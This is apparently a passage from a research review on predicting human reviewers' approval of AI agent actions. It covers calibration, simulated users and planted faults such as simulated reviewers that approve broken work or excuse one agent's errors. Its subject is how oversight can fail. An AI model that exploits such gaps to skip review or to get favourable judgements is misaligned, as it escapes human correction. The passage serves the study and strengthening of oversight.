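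Some of these errors arise because the models can't reliably recognise a rejection even on video. When Hayati and colleagues also gave the models video of the person's response, the best average was still only 0.713. Giving the models more of the earlier work didn't consistently help. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 0.12 when it received chat logs from three earlier steps, but the improvement disappeared when it received the logs from the whole session.

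Hayati and colleagues also had the models predict how satisfied the professionals were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Over half of the ratings were 5, and no model had a smaller average error than always guessing 5. But GPT-6 Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the real ratings, so they distinguished better sessions from worse ones to some degree. For a designer who wants to find dissatisfied users, they would be more useful than the constant guess, despite their larger error.

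### Calibrated probabilities

The rules for when to show a suggestion or defer to a reviewer use probabilities, so a designer who follows them needs a calibrated model. Reviewers approve about 90% of the cases to which a calibrated model gives a 90% chance of approval.

To test this, a designer sorts predictions into groups and compares the average prediction in each group with the actual approval rate. Suppose a model gives 800 permission prompts a 98% chance of approval and another 200 a 70% chance. Reviewers approve 92% of the first group and 75% of the second. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is

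0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 percentage points

If the system skips asking the reviewer whenever the model predicts at least a 98% chance of approval, this error means that it runs 64 actions the reviewer would have rejected, when the designer expected 16. A designer should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold where the system changes its behaviour.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that predicts the overall approval rate for every prompt is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a system decide which questions to skip. A model can also rank cases well while all its probabilities are too high. The designer can often correct those probabilities with a few hundred recent decisions.

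Neither the web study nor Kolab measured calibration, because the models in both had to predict a single outcome. The studies' results can't show whether a system could safely use these models to decide that a question is unnecessary.

### New people and new conditions

A model may do well on a test because it learned the test users' habits during training. Guo and colleagues divided their data by task, so the same users could appear in both the training and the test data. Their test therefore measures how well the model predicts behavior on new tasks by users it may have been trained on. They also left out users who never intervened, so interventions are more common in the test than among all users.

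Predictions are likely to be worse for people who are not in the training data. A designer who plans to offer the model to new people should therefore test it on people left out of training entirely, as Mozannar and colleagues did with their programmers.

A model trained on more data from a different type of user can do better than one trained on a little data from the right type. Guo and colleagues trained separate models for three of their types of user. Each did best on its own type, except that for users who step in late and keep control, the model trained on frequent interveners did better than their own type's model, which had only 11 interventions in its training data.

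Models with adjustable parameters raise a further problem, because the original measure of completeness scores whichever version of a theory fits the data best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this fitted completeness and proposes another measure, probabilistic completeness, which also depends on how likely the theory makes each version in advance.

Suppose the noisy-rational rule fits one reviewer well with a beta of 2 and another with a beta of 0.5. If an action seems better than stopping by 1, the rule gives a 0.88 probability that the first reviewer approves it and a 0.62 probability that the second does. The rule describes both reviewers well after the fact, but a designer doesn't yet know which beta to use for a third.

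Reviewer models should also be tested under changed conditions, since a model fitted to one of the groups in Yan's experiment could fail badly on another. Occupation can matter too. Lawyers in the Kolab recordings modified 41% of the agents' outputs, about twice the rate in any other field, so a model trained mainly on designers or scientists would probably overestimate how often lawyers adopt outputs. A designer can find such failures before users do by holding back a whole occupation, interface or time period from training and testing the model on it.

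### Whether acting on predictions helps

A model can predict well on recorded data without improving the system that uses it, because users respond to the questions the system asks. Unlike most of the studies described so far, Guo and colleagues tested their model in use, in a browser extension that asks for help only when the model predicts that the user is likely to intervene. They invited their original 20 participants to try it, and 4 took part. They then recruited 12 new people. Averaged over six questions, the ratings from these 16 people were 36.8% higher than those the original 20 had given an earlier extension without the model.

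Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gain to predicting interventions, because the underlying agent was the same. However, they didn't assign people to the two extensions at random. The four returning participants may have been those who enjoyed the first study, and the new participants had never used the older extension. They found no significant difference between the new and returning participants, but with only four people in one group, the test could have detected only a very large one.

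The new extension also asked less often, and participants may have liked having fewer interruptions, regardless of when they came. To test whether the timing mattered, a researcher could randomly assign people to the older extension, the new one, or a version that asks as often as the new one but at random steps. If participants rated the last two the same, the model's timing would have made no difference that they noticed.

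Ratings are an incomplete measure of success because a system that stops asking for approval may please its users while carrying out more actions they would have rejected. A trial should also count those actions, for instance by having participants review a random sample of the agent's actions and mark any they would have stopped.

### Replacing people with simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to play the user. This simulated user can talk with an agent while the agent works, and it can judge the result. Only judging the result is reviewing, but much of the evidence is about the conversation.

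*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users wrote longer and more polite messages, gave more details at once and complained less, which made the agent's job easier.

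The researchers combined their measures of conversation, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The human score is a practical upper limit, like the best possible rule in completeness, because a simulated user is unlikely to resemble people more closely than they resemble each other.

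The part of the study closest to reviewing compared GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's work with people's ratings. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall score was too high by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A designer therefore can't correct its ratings by subtracting the same amount from all of them.

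The choice of simulated user can also change how good an agent appears in conversational tests. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points, depending on which language model played the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found a range of 15.2 points across seven simulated users and 375 tasks.

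Jain and Sandhu checked whether the simulated users followed their instructions, rather than whether they resembled people. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. A developer who watched only the success rate would not have noticed that the simulated user was doing part of the agent's work.

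Simulated users represent some people worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in four countries and measured the average gap between an agent's success with simulated users and with real users at each level of task difficulty. In the United States, the gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for participants in India.

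Part of the overall gap may arise because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in only five runs with a simulated user. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks in the "0%" group were probably easier than they looked. That would help explain why people succeeded on 30.8% of them, but not why results differed between groups of speakers, since the simulated success rates were the same for every group.

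### Planting faults in a simulated reviewer

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the study most closely related to reviewing. It examines how researchers test simulated users that inspect an agent's work and decide whether to accept it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues started with a simulated user based on a real session, then gave a copy of it one of ten faults. Some copies pursued a different goal or stopped too early, some approved broken work, and some favoured one agent by excusing its errors. A good test should give the faulty copy a lower score than the original.

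Of three published sets of tests, two caught 6 of the 10 faults and one caught 5. All three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and their ranking. A developer who used a simulated reviewer with this fault to choose between agents could pick the wrong one without any warning from the tests.

The combined scores of the existing tests favoured the copies that approved broken work. In one of the three sets, the researchers compared groups of sound reviewers with groups of only faulty ones, and even the measure that separated them best ranked the sound group higher only 1% of the time. Perhaps an agreeable reviewer looks more consistent because it raises fewer objections.

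Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also built their own set of tests, which caught all ten faults. They designed both the tests and the faults, so this is a less demanding check than one that uses faults chosen by someone else. Their measures of collective behaviour did no better than chance at identifying groups in which up to half the reviewers approved broken work.

A simulated reviewer can fail even on outputs with no planted fault. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, and another supplied only text prompts for creating the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

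A designer can check whether the usual tests of a reviewer model would catch a particular fault by building that fault into a copy of the model. For example, the copy might approve everything from one agent or ignore one kind of risk. If the copy passes the tests, the original's good score is no evidence that it lacks the same fault.

### An older practice from nuclear power

Engineers in nuclear power also predict human decisions. They use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to make particular errors during an accident, and they include these estimates in calculations of a plant's overall risk. In the International HRA Empirical Study, about a dozen teams of analysts used different methods to predict how 14 crews of operators would handle accidents in a control-room simulator in Norway. The teams had to submit their predictions before seeing the results.

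In this study the plant was simulated and the people were real, which is the reverse of testing with a simulated user. Analysts also had to say what would make each task difficult, such as a misleading instrument or a shortage of time, and assessors compared their answers with what the crews had struggled with. A method that predicted the right failure rate could therefore still fail if it gave the wrong reason. Tests of reviewer models rarely check explanations in this way, though a designer could have a process model predict which files a reviewer will open as well as what the reviewer will decide.

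Small probabilities are hard to check, even in a careful study of this kind. If none of 14 crews makes an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 19%, and many of the errors that matter in a plant should be far rarer than that. To partly address this, the researchers made some accidents unusually hard so that more crews would fail. A designer can likewise test a reviewer model on difficult or deceptive requests, but its accuracy on those doesn't give its error rate in ordinary use. The crews also knew they were in a simulator, and reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

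### Which test each use requires

A designer who wants a system to ask fewer questions should compare using the model with always asking and never asking, based on realistic estimates of the burden of each question and the harm from each mistake. The model's probabilities need to be calibrated near the point where the system stops asking. A randomised trial should then show that users lose less time without letting through more actions they would have rejected. For this use, the designer doesn't need an accurate account of the reviewer's reasons, as long as random checks continue after release and reveal when the predictions get worse.

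A model that replaces the reviewer needs a stricter test, because nobody will correct its individual mistakes. Overall agreement is a nearly useless measure when one answer is much more common than the others, so the designer has to measure what share of the reviewer's rejections the model reproduces. Estimating this share to within about 10 percentage points requires around 100 rejections, which would take more than 3,000 randomly chosen prompts if users approve 97% of them. The designer should measure the share separately for different kinds of people, requests and agents, and repeat the test whenever the reviewed system changes. If the purpose is safety, the designer needs a separate test of whether the actions are harmful, since a model that matched the reviewer perfectly would repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

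Correcting a reviewer's feedback requires evidence of what the reviewer would have decided with better information, which past decisions can't provide. To test a correction, a designer can give reviewers fuller information on a random sample of cases and record their new decisions. The natural baseline is to leave the original decisions unchanged. Suppose better information changes 30 of 200 decisions. The baseline is then right 85% of the time. A model that changes 40 decisions, 20 of them correctly, is also right 85% of the time, because it fixes 20 errors and introduces 20 new ones.
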